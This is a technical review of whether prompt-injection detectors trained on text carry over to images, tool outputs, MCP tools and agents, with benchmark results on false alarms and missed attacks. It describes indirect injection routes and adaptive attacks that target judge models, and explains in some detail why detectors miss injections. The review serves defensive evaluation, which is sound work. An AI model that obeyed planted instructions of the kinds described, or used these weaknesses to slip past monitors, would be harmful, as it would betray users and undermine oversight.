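# Whether text-only defences against prompt injection carry over to images, tool outputs and agents

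## What a text-only defence does, and how it can fail on a new kind of input

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text or other content where the model will read it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those from its user or operator. The attack works because the model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any fetched webpages as a single sequence, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts the model should obey.

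NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel. It compares the channel to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that an attacker typed into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Willison (2022) hoped for the same remedy for prompt injection. By April 2023 he had concluded that current model architectures make it extremely difficult, if not impossible.

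The attacker in a direct prompt injection is the system's own user, while in an indirect one it is a third party who controls something the model reads while working, such as an email, webpage or search result, and the user is often the victim. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied attacks by users on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that replaced the model's task or made it reveal its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on systems including Bing's chat assistant. They also pointed out that an attacker can hide instructions in pictures once models accept them.

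A text-only defence is one that accepts only text as input or was trained only on text. Many defences read strings, and a string classifier cannot accept a screenshot at all. Other detectors can process a screenshot, but it is an open question whether what they learned from text still applies to it.

### Classifiers, probes and judges

A detector is any separate component that labels an input as injected or benign. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the common arrangement, a gateway in front of the model. The detector scores one string at a time, and the gateway blocks strings that score above a fixed threshold and forwards the rest unchanged. The detector keeps no record of earlier strings and receives no information about what the model does next.

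The component at the gateway is often a fine-tuned classifier. Developers take a small pretrained language model and adjust its weights on strings labelled "injected" or "benign" until its scores separate the two groups. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has a version with 86 million parameters, is a well-known example. Developers don't give the classifier a definition of an injection, so it learns whatever separates the groups. That may be the presence of an instruction aimed at a model, or a more superficial cue such as the word "ignore", a bossy tone or chat-like prose. On strings that resemble the training data, the superficial cues work about as well as the real one, so good results there don't show which the classifier has learned. The scores are also less reliable than they look. Shire and Kim trained one architecture five times from different random starting points, and the threshold that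 did best on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

A probe reads the model's internal activations instead of the input text. As a model works through its context, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a token is the word fragment in which models read and write). A simple probe takes the numbers $h$ at one layer, multiplies them by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

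$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Developers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples and leave the model itself unchanged. The probe adds very little computation, since the agent computes $h$ anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model normally lack. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a detector that resembles a probe but computes its numbers with a separate small model, so it doesn't read the internal state of the agent it protects.

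A judge is a general-purpose model prompted to say whether an input contains an injection. PromptArmor, for example, prompts GPT-4o to answer yes or no. This approach needs no training set and uses a large model's reading ability. But the judge also reads the attacker's text, so that text can target the judge too. Willison raised this objection in 2022 with an example by Marco Buono, in which one input addressed both the working model and its detector. This is a simple adaptive attack, one that the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defence behaves. NIST adds that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

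Known-answer detection relies on a model's tendency to follow injected instructions. The detector asks a model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model does not repeat the string, it presumably followed an instruction in the text.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an office agent to check whether a supplier has moved a delivery date and, if so, correct the calendar. The software around the model assembles a context from the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured line that names an email-search tool and its arguments. The software runs the search and appends the tool output to the context. This output is usually structured text, such as JSON, with senders, dates and message bodies. The software runs the model again, and the model then calls a tool that changes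 the calendar.

Liu and colleagues write each turn of a web agent's loop as

$$a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, [H_t])$$

where $f$ is the model, $p_u$ the user's request, $p_s$ the system prompt, $H_t$ the record of earlier actions (which some agents omit) and $o_t$ the current observation, that is, what the agent has just read. An attacker who controls a webpage can alter part of $o_t$ and leave every other term alone. That can be enough to change the action $a_t$.

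Developers can place a filter at several points in this loop, and the choice fixes what the filter has to work with.

| Position of the filter | What it receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's request | Chat text | Everything that tools return later |
| On tool descriptions, as the agent loads them | Names, descriptions, parameter lists | Tool outputs, and descriptions that change after the check |
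| On tool outputs, before the model reads them | JSON, HTML or other text | Pictures and sound, unless something converts them to text |
| Inside the model, as it reads | Activations | Any part of the context over which the probe does not run |
| On the next tool call | The proposed action and its arguments | The instruction that led to it |

A filter on the user's request won't catch a hostile email, because the request in the example is innocent. A filter on the next tool call is hard to get right, because changing a calendar or sending a message is often what the user wanted. For indirect injection, the natural place to filter is the tool output.

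### What the Model Context Protocol adds

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets outside servers offer tools, tool descriptions and data to an AI agent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification as revised on 28 July 2026, describes the exchange. The agent's client program asks a server for its list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, parameter schema and description in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server's result goes back to the model.

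Under MCP, a stranger may have written a tool's description, and the model reads it before any tool has run. The list of tools can also change, so a check on the day of installation covers only that day's descriptions. The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes about its behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool result can hold text, images, audio, links and embedded files, plus a separate field of structured data. The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers repeat structured data as text. In one of its own examples, the text is only a one-sentence summary of the structured list. If a client filters the text but passes the structured field to the model, the model receives data that the filter has not checked. If the result contains a link, the filter checks only the address,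 because the content is fetched later. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but this offers little protection when the server is the attacker.

### How an image enters a model

Text also becomes numbers before a model can use it. A tokeniser splits the string into tokens, and a lookup table replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. But a filter can read the string before the tokeniser splits it.

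A typical vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, cuts an image into small square patches. An image encoder turns the patches into embeddings, and a small adapter network converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the request as one sequence. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type, divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so its language model receives the image as 576 embeddings. Models of this type can often read lettering in an image because their training data contained a lot of it. But the system never converts the lettering into a string, so a text filter has nothing to inspect unless the developer adds a component that extracts the text.

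Optical character recognition (OCR) transcribes visible lettering. A captioning model describes the scene in a sentence or two and may not mention the lettering. For a webpage, the developer can instead take text from the page's code or from its accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids. HTML, Markdown, the accessibility tree and a screenshot are all page views, or representations of the page, and they do not all contain the same words. Liu and colleagues find that agent frameworks differ in which views they give the model. Audio raises the same problem, with a transcript in place of the OCR text.

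### Coverage, extraction and recognition

When an instruction gets past a text filter, it helps to know how far through the filter it got. This reference describes that with three working terms of its own.

In a coverage failure, the filter never receives the content that carries the instruction. Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved material, so a hostile webpage reached the model without inspection. The developer has to fix this by routing the content through the filter, because a better classifier would still not receive it.

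An extraction failure occurs when the text version of the content that the filter receives omits the instruction. In EIA, one of the attacks on web agents that Liu and colleagues catalogue, the instruction appears in the page's raw HTML but not in a text list of the page's interactive elements that some agents use. A filter that reads the list therefore misses an attack that reaches an agent reading the HTML. The fix is to have the filter inspect the version the model uses, or to extract text more faithfully.

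In a recognition failure, the filter receives the instruction as text but labels it benign. This is what most people mean when they say that a detector does not generalise. Shire and Kim trained a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, and it caught nearly all attacks in most of their test conditions but only 43.5% of those in the computer code domain. The classifier could read these attacks, but the context around them had changed, and only different training data or a different detector will fix that problem.

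The order matters in practice because fixing one fault can expose the next. A developer who adds OCR to a screenshot agent may find that the classifier, which was trained on chat messages, fails on a page of menu labels and prices. A probe that runs over the whole context avoids coverage and extraction failures by construction, because it works on the model's own processing of whatever arrived, but it can still misclassify the input.

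### Measuring a detector

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of injected inputs that a detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both, so either rate means little without the other. The FPR also depends heavily on which benign inputs the tester chose. Recipes and news items are easy to recognise as benign. A matched negative, a benign input that differs from an attack only in lacking the injection, is harder because the detector can't rely on topic or format.

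AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it gives weight to thresholds no operator would tolerate. TPR at 1% FPR avoids this by measuring the share of attacks caught at a single threshold, set so that the detector flags 1% of benign inputs.

F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flags that are correct, by taking their harmonic mean:

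$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

Precision depends on how common attacks are, and test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of them than real traffic does. If 1% of 1,000,000 tool outputs are attacks, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% catches 9,500 of the 10,000 attacks but also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 benign outputs, so only about 49% of its flags are correct. Its F1 is about 0.65 on this traffic but would be about 0.97 on a test set in which half the inputs were attacks. To make 90% of the flags correct at this attack rate, the developer would have to lower the FPR to roughly 0.11% while keeping the TPR at 95%.

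Agents are more exposed to false flags because they read many inputs per task. If a benign task involves ten tool outputs, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one false flag stops the task is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for webpages, where a false positive rate of 2.48% per piece of text becomes about 15.5% per page, at an average of 6.7 pieces. Both calculations assume independent errors, but a detector that wrongly flags one tool's output format will probably do so every time. Most tasks would then be unaffected, but the few kinds that rely on that tool would be stopped every time.

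A detector with a high F1 can also raise many false alarms on particular subjects, regardless of how common attacks are. Shire and Kim report a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data that still flagged about a third of a set of benign prompts on security-related subjects. They assembled that set to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary traffic can't be estimated from it, though the rate might be similar at a company whose staff write about security all day.

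Tests on tool outputs and screenshots help show whether training on text is enough. For a filter that reads strings to be enough, content from every surface (every route by which untrusted content reaches the model) would have to pass through it, and the extracted string would have to contain whatever the model acts on. For a probe, an instruction in a picture would have to affect the model's activations in much the same way as the same instruction in words. Any detector would also need to have learned what makes something an instruction to the model, but its training may have rewarded it just as well for learning what attacks in chat messages tend to look like.

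## Eighteen text datasets, each left out of training in turn

Text-trained detectors can fail on unfamiliar text as well as on images. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how badly this affects probes. The study pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples. Some datasets contain injections placed in emails, tables or tool outputs. Others contain jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), plainly harmful requests or attempts to extract a password. Five contain only benign text, such as the email archive of the energy company Enron. The probes therefore learned to separate malicious from benign text, a broader distinction than injected versus clean text.

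Each probe is a logistic regression, the weighted sum described earlier, on one model's activations at one layer and one token. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the probe's input is 4,096 numbers at the token that closes the user's message.

### Cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing

Researchers usually test such a probe by cross-validation. They shuffle all the samples, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The probe is never tested on samples it was trained on, but it has been trained on thousands of others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. This is closer to real use, because a company's own emails and tool outputs weren't in the developer's training data either.

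| Model under the probe | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last two AUROCs as printed differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.) On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranks a benign sample above an attack in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when the dataset is left out of training. Fomin chose the layer and token for each model by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so the leave-one-dataset-out AUROCs are, if anything, slightly too high.

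Part of this loss arises because scores can shift up or down together for a whole dataset, which lowers the pooled AUROC even if the ranking within the dataset survives. The best threshold was 0.01 on some datasets and 0.73 on another, which is a problem for an operator who has to choose one. But the ranking within datasets also got worse, with an AUROC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code.

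The loss in accuracy varied widely, from 1.2 to 25.4 points across six datasets with their own test splits, and a developer could not have told from the cross-validation scores which datasets were at risk. The loss also depended on the model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks in tool responses, without having trained on it, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none. Even the 98.9% is hard to interpret, because InjecAgent contains only attacks and no other dataset in the collection consists of tool responses. A probe could score 100% by treating every tool response as malicious, or zero by treating unfamiliar formats as benign.

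The models received every sample in the 18 datasets as text, so the gap includes no coverage or extraction failures. It also doesn't measure how much more performance a detector would lose on images or audio.

### How a probe learns where a sample came from

Fomin merged one small dataset into another, which leaves 17 in the main results. Eleven of these contain only one class, so anything that identifies one of them also predicts its label. Every sample in Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, has the same system prompt about a secret password. A probe that recognises this prompt can classify all of Mosscap correctly without distinguishing an attack from an innocent question. This also works in cross-validation, since the test samples have the same prompt. When Mosscap was left out of training, accuracy on it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

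The email datasets allow a similar shortcut. The Enron messages are all benign, while those in LLMail-Inject, a set from an attack competition, are all malicious. A classifier could separate the two perfectly using any consistent difference in how they lay out an email, but that difference would not help it classify email from other sources.

To test whether the activations carry this kind of information, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for uniform guessing among the 18 datasets. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few dozen features are active at once, and people can often name one, such as "roleplay". Accuracy was 89.1% when the classifier used the raw activations instead.

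A probe needn't use everything its input contains, so Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. The retention of feature $j$ is its smallest weight after the removal of any one dataset, divided by its weight with all datasets present:

$$r_j = \min_d \frac{w_j^{(-d)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's weight after training on all eighteen datasets, and $w_j^{(-d)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $d$. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 that barely changes when most datasets are left out, but falls to 0.1 when one particular dataset is. Its retention is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

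By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends on the cut-off, rising on Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious samples as on benign ones, so a developer who only checked whether a feature separates the classes would have kept them.

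I would not read too much into the word "shortcut", though.

A feature can also lose weight because the removed dataset was the main source of a real kind of attack. When Fomin deleted the 14 features from the Llama probe, its average AUROC on datasets with both classes fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap. Single-class datasets can't fully explain it either, because the accuracy gap still averaged 12.5 points among datasets with both classes, excluding BIPIA (95% attacks).

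### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. Giving small datasets more weight in training made results slightly worse, and balancing the classes had almost no effect. Adversarial training, which penalises a representation if a second classifier can use it to distinguish the datasets, improved results by 0.4 points overall but was unstable between runs. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma improved results by 0.7 points, the largest gain of the seven.

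The most informative attempt, which failed, was to train the probe after removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. Overall performance fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had practically no effect. Performance rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The most likely explanation is that some directions carry information about both which dataset an input comes from and whether it is malicious, so a developer can't remove the first without losing some of the second.

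More datasets of the same general type may not help much either. When Fomin held out BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, so training on two of these indirect-injection datasets had barely helped the probe on the third. On LLMail-Inject, the probe's accuracy was 9.9 points higher without the other two in the training data.

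### Released detectors on the same data

Fomin then ran several released models on the collection, including Prompt Guard 2, the Meta classifier mentioned earlier; Llama Guard 3, Meta's more general safety classifier; and Llama-3.1-8B, used as a judge with a short prompt.

| Detector | Indirect injections flagged | Attacks in tool responses flagged | Benign samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | not tested | 0.4% |
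| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | not tested | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 7.1% | 21.5% | 4.4% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 91.5% | 3.7% |

The probe's large apparent lead over Prompt Guard 2 comes with more false positives on benign text. With the probe's threshold raised until both flagged 0.4% of benign samples, it caught 20.5% of indirect injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% and Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. An agent that reads dozens of inputs per task needs the stricter 0.4% setting.

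The two entries are marked "not tested" because neither Meta classifier has a place for tool definitions, so Fomin left both out of that comparison. For the judge, Fomin wrote the tool information out as ordinary text. A developer could do the same for Prompt Guard 2, so the missing figures don't show that it would fail.

Of two other classifiers, ProtectAI's caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of benign samples, while Deepset's caught nearly all the injections but flagged 82.4% of benign samples. The judge's results depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. Across four prompts, its true-positive rate on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and with the prompt that reached 93% it also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's benign emails. An 8-billion-parameter judge is weak by current standards, so these figures may not hold for larger models.

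The developers of the released detectors may have trained them on some of these datasets, which would also give the detectors an advantage over the probe. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures such overlap directly.

### Changed formats, subjects and styles

Tool outputs often arrive as JSON, and PIDS-Bench tests how that wrapping alone affects a text classifier. Shire and Kim took benign prompts from the security-related set they had built to provoke false alarms and changed only the text around them, adding no instructions. Their DeBERTa classifier, the strongest model they trained, wrongly flagged about 38% of the full set in its original form. It flagged 71.9% of the prompts wrapped as a JSON value, 79.6% of those padded with surrounding text, and 91.8% of those placed behind a prefix that resembles a system prompt.

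A change of subject can make a classifier miss attacks or flag benign text. The DistilBERT classifier that missed most attacks in computer code also flagged 25.4% of benign legal text, compared with 0.2% of benign medical text. The legal figure varied widely between training runs.

Shire and Kim also tried adding difficult benign examples to the training data. Retraining the DeBERTa classifier with 419 such prompts cut false positives on the benchmark's own hand-written prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on security-related prompts from public chat collections the rate only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. Larger pools of the same kind of example did no better than smaller ones. Much as in Fomin's experiments, the new data helped on inputs that resembled it and helped little on others. Shire and Kim did not test examples matched to the public collections, which might work better, and they did not retrain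 with whole sources left out. Their data also covers only single messages in English.

Changing the threshold is unlikely to help when a detector has misclassified an unfamiliar attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for ProtectAI's classifier and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 so that 1% of benign chat prompts would exceed each one, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of text.

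The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the data. The missed attacks scored no more than 0.01 on average, where 1 means certain attack, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a great deal of benign text. All three detectors let through instructions in documents that changed the model's behaviour without any harmful wording, such as an order to answer in another language. A controlled comparison suggested that this happened because the detectors responded more to harmful-sounding content than to the presence of an instruction inside a document. The exact miss rates are somewhat uncertain because the thresholds were based on only 399 benign prompts.

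The largest drop comes from a very small test. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that looks for abrupt changes in writing style within a document. Its F1 was 1.000 on a synthetic set designed with knowledge of the detector, but 0.000 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained injections. The earlier attacks were in capital letters amid calm prose, while the new ones matched the tone of the surrounding text. A fuller set of detectors, including hand-written patterns, caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 benign documents. Those patterns may also have contributed to the perfect score, because the paper credits the style detector with adding only 11.1 points of F1 on the synthetic set. Both sets came from templates, and the tool's developer ran the test.

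At least one detector remains accurate on new text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents DeFuse, a detector for trigger-based injections whose benign training text came only from the Enron emails. On collections it had not seen, its AUROC stayed between 0.9996 and 1.0000. However, DeFuse has a narrower task than Fomin's probes, because it looks for one family of attack in varying surrounding text. The result also applies to passages cut to 100 words. For documents of other lengths, the paper concludes that the threshold must account for length.

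## Fifteen detectors tested on the outputs of an agent's tools

A detector in an agent mostly screens tool outputs, but developers tend to choose one by its score on collections of prompts and documents. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, an October 2026 preprint, Zhuowen Liu tested whether such scores predict performance on tool outputs. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests had shown that probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar text, whereas Liu tested fifteen detectors that other developers had trained and released. All the inputs were text, so nearly all the misses are recognition failures. The exceptions occur in long outputs, because several detectors read only the first 512 tokens.

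### Four benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings for an agent: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing the tasks and goals within each setting gives 629 test cases. Testers can insert an attack at marked places, such as the body of an email or a webpage. The tools return their results as YAML, a text format that lays out records as indented keys and values. Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. Ordinary code, rather than a judge, checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

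*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, while the agent reads and changes database records under a written policy. It isn't a security benchmark and contains no attacks, but it is useful here because its tools and subjects differ from AgentDojo's and its outputs are JSON. Yao and colleagues list 165 tasks, while Liu replayed 675, presumably from a fuller release of the data.

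The attacks for τ-bench came from a third source, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Each request calls for a tool whose response could include text written by a stranger, such as product reviews. Thirty of the instructions are meant to cause direct harm, for example by unlocking a door, and the other 32 are meant to steal data.

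BIPIA is the oldest of the four. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues built it for *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) by inserting instructions at the start, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and answers to programming questions. The text attacks fall into three groups. Task-irrelevant attacks add a request unrelated to the user's, task-relevant attacks change how the model answers the user's request, and targeted attacks are meant to cause a specific malicious outcome. The code attacks fall into two groups, code that gathers information and code that alters the system. The benchmark has separate training and test sets, each with its own attacks. Its inputs are documents, and no agent calls any tools.

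### Replaying the correct tool calls

To measure false positives, Liu ran AgentDojo's correct tool calls in the unmodified environment, without a language model, and recorded each output as an agent would receive it. This gave 339 outputs, all benign because the environment contained no attacks.

To create the injected outputs, Liu placed an attack at every marked place, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its counterpart in the clean run. Liu had first tried searching each output for the text of the attack, but YAML breaks long text across lines, so every output carrying one of the attacks was labelled "benign".

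τ-bench has no marked places for attacks, so Liu put InjecAgent's instructions into product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. The result was 584 injected outputs to set against 1,533 benign ones. From BIPIA, Liu used emails, tables and programming answers, with attacks from the test half only.

The benign examples in the AgentDojo comparison are outputs that the attack could not reach, such as confirmation messages, and don't include clean versions of the emails and reviews that carried attacks. A detector could therefore score well by flagging any output that contains text written by a stranger. This probably doesn't explain the best results, since the top detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 clean outputs at its default threshold, and those do include the emails and reviews. But the comparison probably overstates how well weaker detectors perform. By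 my arithmetic from Liu's figures, the classifier PIGuard flagged about 42% of the clean outputs where an attack could have been placed and 20% of the others.

### "Password updated."

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a single field with the message "Password updated." PIGuard gives this output a score of 1.00, the highest possible, although no attacker was involved. If the software drops flagged outputs, the agent never receives confirmation that the password was changed. If it stops the task instead, the bill goes unpaid.

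Liu therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the benign AgentDojo outputs, which blocked 58 of the 97 tasks (59.8%).

| Detector, at its default threshold | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Benign τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
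| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The result for ProtectAI's classifier agrees with an earlier test. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues ran it on every tool output of a GPT-4o agent and stopped the agent whenever the classifier flagged one. They found that false positives substantially reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

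PIGuard's false alarms are more surprising, because its developers tried to prevent them. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) describe an earlier version, which gave the same scores as PIGuard on everything Zhuowen Liu tested. They noticed that classifiers often react to single words such as "ignore". After a first round of training, they fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. On a separate set of harmless sentences full of trigger words, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, compared with 56.6% for ProtectAI v2.

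That advantage nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, where the two detectors flagged almost the same share of benign outputs. Li and Liu's remedy addressed trigger words in sentences, but tool outputs seem to set off the classifier for other reasons.

False-alarm rates on ordinary prose are also a poor guide to those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of webpages and 1.2% of business emails, far below its rates on tool outputs. The two agent benchmarks agreed fairly well about which detectors raise the most false alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but the rates themselves were less stable. From AgentDojo to τ-bench, Prismor's rate rose sevenfold, while the rate for Meta's first Prompt Guard fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. A developer can use an existing agent benchmark to rule out the worst detectors, but would need tool outputs from their own company to estimate how many tasks a detector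 will block.

### Detection rankings that change with the benchmark

To compare detection fairly, Liu set each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark, so that it flagged 1% of the benign inputs there.

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | TPR at 1% FPR, τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
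| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. A developer who had read only BIPIA results would have good reason to choose it. In 2025, for example, Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection well.

Liu compares the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at the detectors two at a time. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then for $n$ detectors without ties

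$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, about what two random rankings would give. Of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen detectors, 53 are in the same order in both rankings and 52 are in opposite orders. The correlation between BIPIA and τ-bench is 0.31.

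Even the two agent benchmarks have a correlation of only 0.28, with 67 of the 105 pairs of detectors ranked in the same order. None of the three correlations differs significantly from zero. But a test on only fifteen detectors could easily miss a moderate correlation, so I would conclude that a detector's rank on one benchmark is a weak guide to its rank on another rather than no guide at all.

The AgentDojo percentages are also less precise than they appear. The 585 benign outputs appear to be 195 outputs, each repeated for three attack templates. One percent of 585 is just under six, and each distinct output counts three times, so the threshold allows false alarms on only one distinct output. Each detector's AgentDojo result therefore depends on how it scores one or two benign outputs. For one of the judges that Liu tested, the 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

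PIGuard's result is poor even allowing for this problem, since its interval is 0.0% to 4.4%, and it still caught only 7.9% of attacks with five other templates. At its default threshold, though, it caught 73.1% of the attacks while flagging 20.0% of the benign outputs. It gives some harmless outputs scores as high as those of the attacks, so raising the threshold enough to stop flagging those outputs also makes it miss attacks.

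### Tracing the scores to the training data

Two of the fifteen detectors come with enough published training data to check for overlap with the benchmarks. Liu searched both sets for the opening words or other markers of the benchmarks' attacks.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 whole emails, tables and programming answers from BIPIA, with and without attacks. They contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from the test half, which Liu used to test PIGuard. But Yi and colleagues had written both halves in the same way and inserted them into the same kinds of document. When Liu included the training-half attacks too, PIGuard's TPR was 97.9%, only slightly higher than the 95.1% on the unseen attacks alone. Its BIPIA score, like the cross-validation scores of Fomin's probes, therefore reflects performance on new samples from a familiar source.

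The most informative comparison uses InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of them, but only as short prompts that paired an attack with a generic request. When Liu placed all 62 inside τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. If PIGuard had mainly memorised attack wording, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

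Only nine attacks were new to PIGuard. If Liu used all 62 about equally often, those nine account for roughly 85 of the 584 outputs, leaving an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way. The nine may also be easier to detect than the rest. Memorised wording therefore probably doesn't give a large benefit, but the comparison can't exclude a small one.

Horizon-Labs is an open classifier from 2026, built to screen untrusted content before it reaches an agent. Liu examined five public datasets in its training mix, which contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The classifier still scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Liu's search could only find exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrases.

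Liu concludes from these two cases that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that similar attack wording matters much less.

### Judges and harmless-sounding instructions

None of the detectors above receives the user's request, which might help to distinguish an instruction the user wanted from one that a stranger planted. Liu tested this with two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the request and one tool output, with the question whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Instead of a plain yes or no, Liu recorded how probable the model found each answer:

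$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

This gives a score to which we can apply a threshold. At 1% FPR, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks. That is a respectable result for models with no training for the task, and Llama's result can't come from memorising AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release. But Horizon-Labs did better on both benchmarks with 308 million parameters, about a twenty-fifth of the judges' size. Judges built on larger models may well do better.

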